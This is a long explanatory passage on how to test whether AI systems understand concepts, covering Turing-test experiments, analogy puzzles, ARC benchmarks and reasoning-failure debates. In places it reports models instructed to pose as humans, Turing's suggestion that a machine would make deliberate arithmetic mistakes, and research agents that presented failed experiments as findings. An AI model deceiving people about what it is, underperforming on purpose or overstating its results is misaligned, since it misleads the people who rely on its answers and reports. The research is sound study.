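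How much practical skill matters depends on the concept. A colour-blind man may know that ripe tomatoes are red, that red lights mean stop and that pink is closer to red than to green. If he can't pick out a red jumper, it seems more natural to attribute this to his eyesight than to his concept of red. Poor eyesight doesn't explain why someone who can read and count syllables, and who talks well about haiku, can't recognise one, and recognising haiku is a central use of the concept. Physics falls somewhere in between. Collins could judge whether an argument about noise was sound, but the tests excluded mathematics, so they could not show whether he understood ideas that require calculation to use properly.

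An interactional expert also does more than the models that defined concepts correctly and then misapplied them. Collins had to apply what he knew to questions he had not seen. If a language model can do that under expert questioning, its lack of a body or a laboratory is a weak reason to deny that it understands the concepts involved. Collins argued in 1996, long before language models, that a computer could not be intelligent because it could not be socialised, that is, brought up within a community of speakers. His argument is about how a system acquires language, which its answers in a conversation may not reveal. Searle's Chinese Room also raises the question of whether even perfect answers would be enough to show understanding.

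### ELIZA and the Turing test

Conversation can also make a system seem to understand far more than it does. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that looked for certain words in a message and used simple rules to turn the message into a reply. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, who can respond to a remark about someone's mother by asking about the family. The user supplies all the facts, and the program never has to give an answer that could be wrong. People nevertheless attributed human qualities to it, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect.

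*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) included ELIZA in an experiment with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. In each game, an interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was human. Some language models were told only to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a *persona*, the character of a shy 19-year-old who used slang, usually wrote fewer than five words and did not know much about the world.

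| System | Persona? | Games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual people did. The persona doubled the model's score, but it can't have given the model a better grasp of any concept. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although GPT-4o could discuss Pareto optimality and ELIZA could not. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI system wouldn't be so rude.

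The interrogators could have asked searching questions but mostly had no reason to. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited writing style to explain their choices. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Turing had foreseen part of this, suggesting that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. The same mistakes would lower its score on an arithmetic exam.

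Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how human a system seems. They doubt that GPT-4.5 passed through superficial tricks alone, because it had to seem more human than a real person each time. But a machine can do that through style if the interrogator is judging by style. Their better evidence is that interrogators usually identified ELIZA as the machine, so they were not simply guessing. Still, telling some machines from people is a different skill from telling whether someone understands a concept.

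A better way to judge understanding would be to drop the human competitor, as Turing's viva does, and have a specialist question the system knowing that it is a machine. Slang and short answers would then help the system little. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, who might be better at detecting machines, but a physicist should be the one to test a system's grasp of gravitational waves.

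### Passing a rule to someone else

Even a specialist may be too generous to a fluent explanation. One remedy is to ignore how good the explanation sounds and see whether it works when somebody follows it. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, do something like this with pairs of language models:

1. The first model receives a rule, such as "the joke ends with a surprise", and labels a set of texts according to whether they fit.
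2. The second model sees the texts and labels but not the rule, and writes a rule that would produce those labels.
3. The researchers have new texts labelled under both rules and measure how well the labels match.

The third step matters because the second model can write words that sound like the original rule without being able to apply it to new cases, as Spangher and colleagues note.

Counting matches can be misleading. If 90 texts out of 100 don't fit the original rule, a second rule that rejects everything will match 90% of the labels, even though its labels don't help distinguish texts that fit from those that don't. The researchers therefore use *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much knowing one set of labels reduces uncertainty about the other. The rule that rejects everything scores 0. If half the texts fit the original rule, a second rule that produces identical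 labels scores 1 bit, and one that gets 90% of each half right scores about 0.53.

They applied this method to 1,270 concepts used in judging work such as jokes, stories and computer code, with 14 models of different sizes. For comparison, they used simple rules that a program could check, such as "contains at least one question mark". The models' scores reached the level set by these rules for 321 concepts, were still rising with the models' ability for 884, and levelled off below that level for 65. Many of the 65 depended on knowledge of social groups, such as a community's in-jokes. GPT-5.6, which was far more capable than the 14 models, did not reach the required level on any of them either.

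These results are better evidence about whether a rule can be put into words than about whether the second model understands it, because in the main experiments the first model applied both rules to the new texts. When the second model applied its own rule instead, the average score on 55 concepts fell from 0.052 to 0.040 bits. Both scores are low. If half the texts fitted a concept, 0.052 bits would correspond to matching about 63% of the labels.

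Two models can also agree on a mistake. Suppose the first labels any three lines with 17 syllables in total as a haiku, and the second learns this rule from those labels. Their labels will match perfectly, and both will be wrong about the 4-9-4 poem. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Where human labels were available, they found that higher scores tended to go with more accurate labels, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.68. But a high score for one concept doesn't show that the rule is correct, so someone who knows what a haiku is has to check the labels.

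The second model can't ask questions either, so the method loses the main advantage of conversation but produces a more objective score. An examiner could combine the two by questioning a system about its rule, then checking whether a person who knows nothing about the subject can apply the final version.

### Experts judging a week's work

A conversation covers only what an examiner thinks to ask in an hour or so, while a long project requires a system to make many decisions unprompted. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. These agents are language models that can run programs and use tools by themselves. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data given to a certain type of model. Each agent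 ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computers for experiments.

Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. They had spent months on the same questions, and the agents couldn't have found the answers online. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their early hypotheses resembled the researchers' own. But the agents abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings.

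The reviewers' comments are more informative than the marks. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal could help. An AI reviewer the agent had consulted made nearly the same criticism, that six failed statistics could not rule out all the others. The agents generally responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed better experiments. This resembles the gap between stating what a character knows and predicting what the character will do. The system could state that a few failures don't prove a general negative, but this principle had too little effect on its research.

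The agent may instead have understood the criticism without seeing how important it was, because the AI reviewers listed serious and minor faults together. The agents also used less than half of their budget for running the models, which suggests that they managed the project badly. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the failures came from a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon an early idea. A mark for a whole paper combines all of these factors with the agent's grasp of many separate concepts.

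The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw similar failures, so the problem was not unique to Claude. But two projects are too few to tell how often agents fail this way.

The reviewers did not give the agents an oral exam. Nguyen could have asked why six failed statistics counted against all the others, then described a different study with the same flaw and asked whether its conclusion followed. He would have learned more about the agent's grasp of that principle from the answers than from a mark for the whole paper.

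## What does a good analogy show?

A reviewer can test whether the agent sees an analogy by describing a second study with the same flaw and asking whether its conclusion follows. Suppose that in the second study, a birdwatcher finds no herons at six ponds and concludes that the county has none. This study resembles the one about statistics taken from inside a language model only in how the evidence relates to the conclusion. In both, a few failures can't support such a sweeping claim. A system that had only stored a sentence about failed statistics could easily miss the similarity.

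### Structure mapping

In 1983, the psychologist Dedre Gentner published an influential account of analogy, which she called *structure mapping*. On her account, a person pairs the objects in one situation with those in another and carries over the relations between them, while ignoring most of what is true of each object by itself. When we compare an atom to the solar system, the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electrons to the planets. The analogy relies on the fact that the sun attracts the planets and they revolve around it, and ignores the sun's yellow color.

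People also ignore some relations. When they compare the atom to the solar system, they don't infer that the nucleus is hotter than the electrons, even though the sun is hotter than the planets. Gentner argues that this is because people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, especially a causal one. The sun's attraction helps explain why the planets revolve around it, but its temperature does not.

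Gentner and her colleagues later wrote stories to test whether people match causes or surface details. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reprints one about Julius, a mule who sees some pears, suspects they are rotten and wants one so he can check. The pears are too high for him to reach, and he is disappointed. The reader then chooses the better match from two stories about Cindy, who sees some records in a shop. In one, she suspects the records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but can't afford them. In the other, she wants the records, can't afford them, and consoles herself that they are probably boring.

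Both stories contain the same girl, shop and records, so these details don't show which one matches Julius's story. Only the first matches, because there Cindy's low opinion of the records gives her a reason to want them. In the second, she forms that opinion after failing to get them.

Lewis and Mitchell noticed that in an earlier experiment with 18 such problems, GPT-4 chose correctly 16 times when the right story came first but only 11 times when it came second. The order would not affect a reader who had matched the causes. They also found that the right story often followed the original story sentence by sentence, which offered a possible shortcut. When they rewrote the right stories to remove this resemblance, the change seemed to affect the models more than it affected people.

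### Experts and beginners

Experts and beginners in physics differ in a similar way. The psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues asked both groups to sort textbook problems into sets that went together. Beginners tended to sort by appearance, putting pulley problems together, while experts sorted by the physical law involved, according to the Carnegie Foundation's *The Assessment of "Understanding"* (2008).

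Three physics problems illustrate the difference. The first is to find the speed of a block after it slides down a smooth ramp, the second is to find how much friction keeps a block from sliding down a ramp, and the third is to find the speed of a pendulum at the bottom of its swing. A beginner might group the two ramp problems, but an expert would probably group the first problem with the pendulum, because in both the object speeds up as it loses height, and conservation of energy gives its speed.

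Sorting physics problems by principle is good evidence that a beginner has learned some physics, since sorting them by appearance would have produced different groups. It is weaker evidence for a language model, which may have been trained on many similar problems labeled with the principle. The Carnegie Foundation essay recommends a stricter test, in which students write their own problems to illustrate a principle.

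### Familiar and new analogies

A language model that compares an atom to the solar system gives us very little evidence that it understands atoms, because textbooks have repeated the comparison for about a century. The model could also have memorised where the comparison fails, since textbooks explain that too. Under the laws that govern ordinary charged objects, an electron circling the nucleus like a planet would lose energy and spiral into it.

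An examiner learns more by choosing the two subjects herself and asking how their parts correspond. Suppose she asks a candidate to compare Pareto optimality to packing a suitcase. A good answer might match one person with shirts and another with shoes, and the amount each person gets with the number of each item packed. The suitcase is then "Pareto optimal" if no repacking would fit in more of one item without leaving out some of the other.

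The examiner can now ask about a suitcase full of shirts. It still meets the definition, because adding shoes would mean removing a shirt. It corresponds to giving everything to Ann, which is also Pareto optimal if she always prefers to have more. But the analogy fails when we ask which suitcase is best. The traveller owns all the clothes and can decide that one pair of shoes is worth three shirts, while Pareto optimality provides no way to weigh Ann's gains against Ben's losses. A candidate who sees this understands an important limit of the concept.

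An examiner can't be sure that a comparison is absent from the training data, although picking the second subject at random would help. New analogies are also hard to grade because several answers may be good. Much of the research on language models has therefore used puzzles with short answers.

### The letter-string puzzle

Douglas Hofstadter devised one of the simplest of these puzzles. If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? Most people answer ijl, but other rules also fit the example.

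| Rule | ijk becomes |
|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet | ijl |
| Replace the last letter with d | ijd |
| Replace every c with d | ijk |
| Write abd whatever the string is | abd |

Only the first rule describes the change as a relation between letters, so most people think it gives the best analogy. Researchers usually mark answers based on the other rules wrong, although nothing in the puzzle rules them out.

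Someone who has seen many of these puzzles might answer ijl from habit, so critics later reordered the alphabet. In one version it runs:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

In this alphabet, v follows h and f follows b, so if qah becomes qav, then kwb becomes kwf. A solver who went back to the ordinary alphabet might answer kwc. The relation is the same as in the original puzzle, but the familiar order of letters no longer helps.

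### GPT-3 and the altered alphabets

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 and 57 students many kinds of letter-string puzzles. In some, the second string ran backwards or used numbers. One asked what "cold cool warm" becomes if abc becomes abd, and the natural answer is "cold cool hot". GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students' odds. If the students got half of the puzzles right, for example, GPT-3 would get about 64% right. The model and the students also tended to have trouble with the same kinds of puzzles. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve new problems by analogy.

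Hodel and West (2023) objected in *Response* that letter-string puzzles appear on many websites, so GPT-3's training data might have included similar ones. They used the alphabet above and changed some steps from one letter to two, so that qah would become qag instead of qav. With both changes, GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of six kinds of puzzle, while 121 students did about as well as on the originals. GPT-3 still did well at sorting letters and at removing a repeated one. Neither task requires supplying a letter that isn't already in the string, and removing a repeated letter doesn't require knowing the alphabet.

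Lewis and Mitchell changed the positions of between 2 and 20 letters in the alphabet, or replaced the alphabet with symbols. They also altered a second kind of puzzle from Webb and colleagues' study, a three-by-three grid of digits with one missing. The blank had always been at the bottom right, so they moved it.

| Puzzle | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple letter strings, average over all alphabets | 75% | 45% |
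| Letter strings with one further complication | 36% | 27% |
| Digit grids, blank at the bottom right | 72% | 81% |
| Digit grids, blank in a random position | 77% | 48% |
| Grids with symbols in place of digits | 70% | 79% |

On the simple strings, people's accuracy stayed about the same as the alphabet became stranger, while the models' accuracy fell. GPT-3 averaged 49%. When Lewis and Mitchell added a complication, such as a longer second string, people did badly too, and the gap between people and GPT-4 shrank from 30 percentage points to 9. So the altered alphabets are clear evidence of a difference only on the easiest puzzles.

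### Was the problem counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that GPT-4 had trouble counting. To solve a puzzle with a reordered alphabet, the model must work out how far apart two letters are in an unfamiliar list. When they asked GPT-4 to do only this, it was right 10.8% of the time.

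They then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles without code, but with code it did about as well as people. When they told the same system not to use code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code and not from another difference in the test setup. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step without code helped only a little.

The preprint of this reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), shows how GPT-4 solved one problem. It was asked what kwbf becomes if qahv becomes qahm. It wrote a short program to find each letter's position, counting from zero, and found that the letters of qahv are at positions 12, 13, 14 and 15, while those of qahm are at 12, 13, 14 and 17. It concluded that the last letter moves two places and used more code to produce the right answer, kwbt. Nobody had told it to use code or that positions mattered.

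GPT-4 made 50 mistakes on 120 puzzles in the preprint, but many of them followed a reasonable rule. In one puzzle, xklyw becomes xylkw, and the task is to change hrqaj in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters by the reordered alphabet, which turns hrqaj into jrqah. But swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the first change, and it turns hrqaj into haqrj. In the published version, 38% of GPT-4's mistakes followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in an earlier study by Lewis and Mitchell.

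These results make it hard to argue that GPT-4 could solve only puzzles it had seen before, because it did equally well on an alphabet that Webb and colleagues had just invented. But counting may have been more than a side issue, since in a reordered alphabet, finding out that v follows h is part of working out how the two strings are related. The code turned an unfamiliar puzzle about letters into a familiar one about numbers, and GPT-4 then had to identify the change and apply it to the second string. Webb and colleagues point out that people also solve hard problems by turning them into familiar ones.

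GPT-4 didn't always count when it needed to. On ten puzzles in the preprint, it had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. It got nine wrong because it treated the new letter as the next one in the alphabet without checking. On the tenth, it used code to measure the gap and answered correctly. Webb and colleagues take this as further evidence that counting was the difficulty. It also shows that GPT-4 failed to check the relation on which each puzzle depended, and being able to run code helps only if the system uses it for that check.

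Trouble with counting doesn't obviously explain the results on the digit grids either. GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions of a sample grid, but its score fell from 81% to 48% when the blank was moved. Webb and colleagues did not address this result because they were replying to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell that covered only letter strings.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the leading models of 2026 on reordered alphabets. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small models on the ordinary alphabet. After two solved examples, both could usually replace the last letter of a string with the letter that follows it in the alphabet. Replacing the first letter with the one that precedes it in the alphabet was harder, and one model, Gemma, supplied the right letter only 23.6% of the time. Much larger models may do both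 tasks easily.

### ConceptARC

Other researchers use puzzles made of coloured grids. In 2019 François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) presents a simpler set organised around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, which makes 480 tasks. The "inside and outside" puzzles vary both the shapes and what the solver has to do with them.

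*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported that people solved 91% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 25%. Newer models soon caught up. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 solved about 76% when it received the grids as numbers and could run code, compared with 73% for people on their first attempt.

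Beger and colleagues also asked each model to state the rule it had used. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to list the colours that appeared least often and pick the one with the second-lowest code number. The numbers were arbitrary, but the rule fitted all the examples and happened to produce the right answer.

About 27% of correct answers from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a rule that was either unintended, like this one, or wrong, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. A stated rule may not be the one a model used, but it matched the model's grid in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked.

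The difference between o3 and people may be smaller than it looks. The researchers could not classify the rules behind another 19% of people's correct answers. If all of these rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. o3 solved at most about 55% of all tasks by the intended rule (0.73 × 0.76), while people solved between 54% and 68% that way, depending on how many of the unclassified rules were intended. People also saw coloured pictures, so code numbers could not mislead them.

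Even so, a model can get the right grid without using the concept the puzzle was meant to test. It can also state the intended rule but get the grid wrong, as o3 did on some tasks when it received the grids as pictures. It stated the intended rule for 40% of tasks but produced the right grid for only 29%.

Using more test grids can catch unintended rules without anyone having to read the rules. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles and used it to make 100 for each of the 16 concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle. The colour in the middle of a row won't have the second-lowest code number every time, so Claude's rule would probably fail on at least one of the ten.

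Mondorf and colleagues tested models that anyone can download, which are generally weaker than the leading commercial ones. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A solver with an independent 63.5% chance on each grid would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles, so the models must have been reliable on some puzzles and unreliable on others. A solver who knew every rule but got 5% of grids wrong by accident would get all ten right on about 60% of the puzzles. The models did best on concepts like "centre" and worst on counting and ordering.

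### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

The newest version of Chollet's benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games. A system receives no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports two very different scores for the model on the games in the "semi-private" test set.

The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has a Standard harness that is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work.

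| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology site TNW, notes that Astra did better with reasoning switched off in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Yet OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the 99.9% score simply to Astra. Many reports, including one by TNW, compared that score with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison, with both models in the Standard harness, is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

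Each score measures Astra together with a harness, so we have to specify the system before we can say what it understands. Which score is more informative depends on the question. If we want to know whether Astra can discover the rules of an unfamiliar game, the higher score is better evidence, because a player that loses part of its earlier reasoning may fail even after working out the rules. Human players can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But ARC Prize believes that a system with truly general intelligence should also succeed in the Standard harness, where it has to decide what to write down.

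As developers add more software around a model, it becomes harder to say which system earned a score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes "refinement loops", in which a program repeatedly proposes a solution to a puzzle, gets feedback and improves it. Developers have built some of these around commercial models. Astra has also played ARC-AGI-3 while able to run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a path, fight and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools combined.

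The score is substantial evidence of abstraction. ARC Prize has not published the semi-private games, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised solutions. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it also used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. A system that tried moves at random would usually need far more. ARC Prize is nevertheless "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

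ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on whether a system completes levels and how many actions it takes, so an unintended rule can score as well as the intended one if it works in the game being played. Astra's notes give some idea of its rules. In one game, it planned a move as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 are colour codes. ARC Prize found these notes precise, but it reports no systematic comparison of Astra's rules with the intended ones, like the one Beger and colleagues made for ConceptARC.

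A model can use 8 as a name for a colour, but its rules shouldn't depend on 8 being less than 10. Beger and colleagues report preliminary signs that models had become too dependent on the usual colour numbers in the two earlier ARC benchmarks. To test this in ARC-AGI-3, researchers could renumber the colours and leave everything else unchanged. If Astra's rules are about how the objects interact, its score should stay about the same.

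## Does a failed test show that understanding is absent?

Failures need the same scrutiny as passes, because a failure counts against understanding only to the extent that a system with the concept would probably have passed. For example, GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when the software did not preserve its earlier reasoning, which means much of that shortfall had little to do with whether it could work out the games' rules.

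### Other causes of failure

A system that has the concept can still fail for several reasons:

- The instructions may be unclear, like the word "reasonable" in the question about Mary's mouldy crisps.
- The answer format may get in the way, as when a model favours the right answer in a list but can't produce it unaided.
- The task may need too much memory or too long an answer. A student who knows how to multiply may get 213 × 261 wrong without pen and paper.
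- The input may be unfamiliar. Someone who knows what a haiku is can't judge one in a language she doesn't speak.
- The test may contain an error, as Benny's answer key did.

Unfamiliar input is the most doubtful excuse for a failed test, because understanding a concept means being able to use it in new cases. The excuse is good only when the unfamiliar part is separate from the concept being tested, as the language of the poem is.

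### Fair comparisons

Psychologists who study infants have long faced this problem. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when researchers showed infants objects resting on a surface and objects floating in mid-air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, apparently surprised. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, concludes that infants do know about gravity and may drop toys simply because they have poor control of their hands.

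A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that he lacked the ability, not just a way to show it.

Firestone wants researchers to take the same care with machines, and describes three ways of doing so for programs that classify images:

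- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a network misclassify it. When researchers made networks view images through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to turn a cat into a "dog" made it look like a dog to people too, at least at a glance.
- Give people the machine's limits. One network labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who also had to choose from a list agreed with such labels more often than chance.
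- Give each a task that suits it. People recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a certain size, when they abruptly fail. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but researchers had selected the patches using people's results. With patches selected using the networks' results, the networks failed abruptly too.

These experiments weaken particular arguments that machines see very differently from people, but they don't show that the two see alike. For example, people and networks still needed different patches.

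One failure held up under this scrutiny. Nine networks could learn to judge whether two shapes were touching, but did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned nothing useful from a million. Poor vision couldn't explain this, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Firestone limits the conclusion to networks of that design, which is now old.

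### Task demands in language models

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether the same problem affects language models. A *task demand* is a challenge unrelated to the ability being tested. In a test of arithmetic, putting the sum in a story adds a task demand because it also requires reading, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

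Researchers gave 13 models the same problems in more and less demanding formats. To test grammar, for example, they asked each model which of two sentences was more correct, "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the less demanding version, they checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. For puzzles with missing digits, the more demanding version required the model to write the answer, while the other tested whether it assigned the right answer a higher probability than the other answers provided.

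Models generally did better in the less demanding format, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. The effect of size on the gap was statistically significant for three of the four abilities tested. When Hu and Frank followed one model through its training, abilities also showed up earlier in the less demanding format. A developer who used only the harder format might think a new ability had appeared when the model had just become better at taking the test.

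Less demanding tests, however, can overestimate what a model can do. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model must find the coat's price. The correct answer is $1.50, and the tempting wrong answer is $3. On problems like this, small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they preferred other answers much more strongly. A model can therefore pass a test that compares only those two answers without being able to solve the problem.

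Comparing models with people can also be unfair if only the people are prepared for the test. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a case in which people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

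Researchers often assume that people would pass a test without giving it to any. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the habit of measuring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation". *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies the term to criticisms of neural networks. The people who failed half of the altered false-belief stories are a good reason to test this assumption.

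### Must a machine do it our way?

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish two mistakes. *Auxiliary oversight* is assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability. *Mechanistic chauvinism* is assuming that a machine lacks an ability, however well it performs, because it works differently from a person. They argue that a network can add if it has learned a general method of addition, even one that no human uses. Only storing a huge table of sums, as LOOK-UP does, isn't enough.

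Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, since these are the clearest examples we have, but they don't think a machine must match them in every respect. On this view, Claude's rule about colour codes was flawed because it would fail on other grids, not because it differed from a human rule.

This seems right, but it makes testing harder, because a judge needs a wider range of tests before concluding that an unfamiliar method is general.

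### *The Illusion of Thinking*

A dispute that began in 2025 shows how difficult failures can be to interpret. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another of three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 (255 for 8 disks) |
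| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers by sliding or jumping forward | (n + 1)² − 1 (24 for n = 4) |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is present | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Rises roughly in line with the number of blocks |

The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each had to list every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on every type of puzzle beyond a certain size. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks and almost none with nine. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed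 a general ability to solve such problems.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the largest puzzles needed answers longer than the models could write. At about ten tokens (words or word fragments) per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes about 82,000, while most of the models were limited to 64,000. The Apple team has since dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before the limit, and suggests that they stopped early because the answer was getting long. This would explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move near the start of the list. With ten disks, where the solution takes 1,023 moves, the first wrong move typically came within the first hundred or so.

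Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that a puzzle with N pairs and a boat for k people can be solved only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. With a boat for three, the limit is five pairs, but the original study included puzzles with six or more. A system will fail an impossible puzzle whether or not it understands the task, so the failure has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. The revised study leaves these puzzles out, but reports that most models were already failing at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

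### Slips or misunderstanding?

A solver who knows exactly how the Tower of Hanoi works will still fail if she makes one mistake in a long list of moves. The next table shows how often she would finish without a mistake if every move carried the same small risk of error.

| Disks | Moves | Success with 0.1% slips | Success with 1% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
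| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |

The last column looks much like a collapse, although the solver understands ten disks as well as five. A constant slip rate doesn't quite fit the Apple results, though. Claude was almost perfect with five disks, which suggests a rate nearer 0.1%, but with ten disks it made its first mistake around the 100th move, which suggests about 1%. The risk per move evidently grew, perhaps because larger puzzles are harder to keep track of or because Claude applied its method less consistently.

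Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the solution method, and accuracy did not improve. They took this as a sign that the models could not follow logical steps. But supplying the method would not help a model that could already produce it. To answer this objection, they repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and found the same pattern. However, the method they supplied for that puzzle was to try possible moves and backtrack when stuck, so the model still had to search for the solution.

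*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a cleaner test. The researchers kept the number of disks at ten and varied only how many moves the model had to list. They also gave it a rule for finding which disk to move at each step: write the number of the move in binary and count from the right to the first 1. Move 12 is 1100, where the first 1 is third from the right, so disk 3 moves. Accuracy still collapsed on long lists, in a way that matched a formula for small random errors adding up.

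*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It divided the Tower of Hanoi into single moves, asked a model for each move several times, and accepted an answer once it led the others by a set number of votes. The system made over a million moves, about as many as 20 disks require, without an error.

Voting corrects occasional slips but not a consistent misunderstanding. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its votes are independent, and an answer needs a lead of four votes to win. The wrong answer will win about once in 96 million moves. But if the model consistently applied a wrong rule, the wrong answer would win every time the rule produced one. The success is therefore good evidence that the model could apply the rules to a single move. It is weaker evidence that one model could plan and carry out the whole solution, because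 the researchers had divided up the task.

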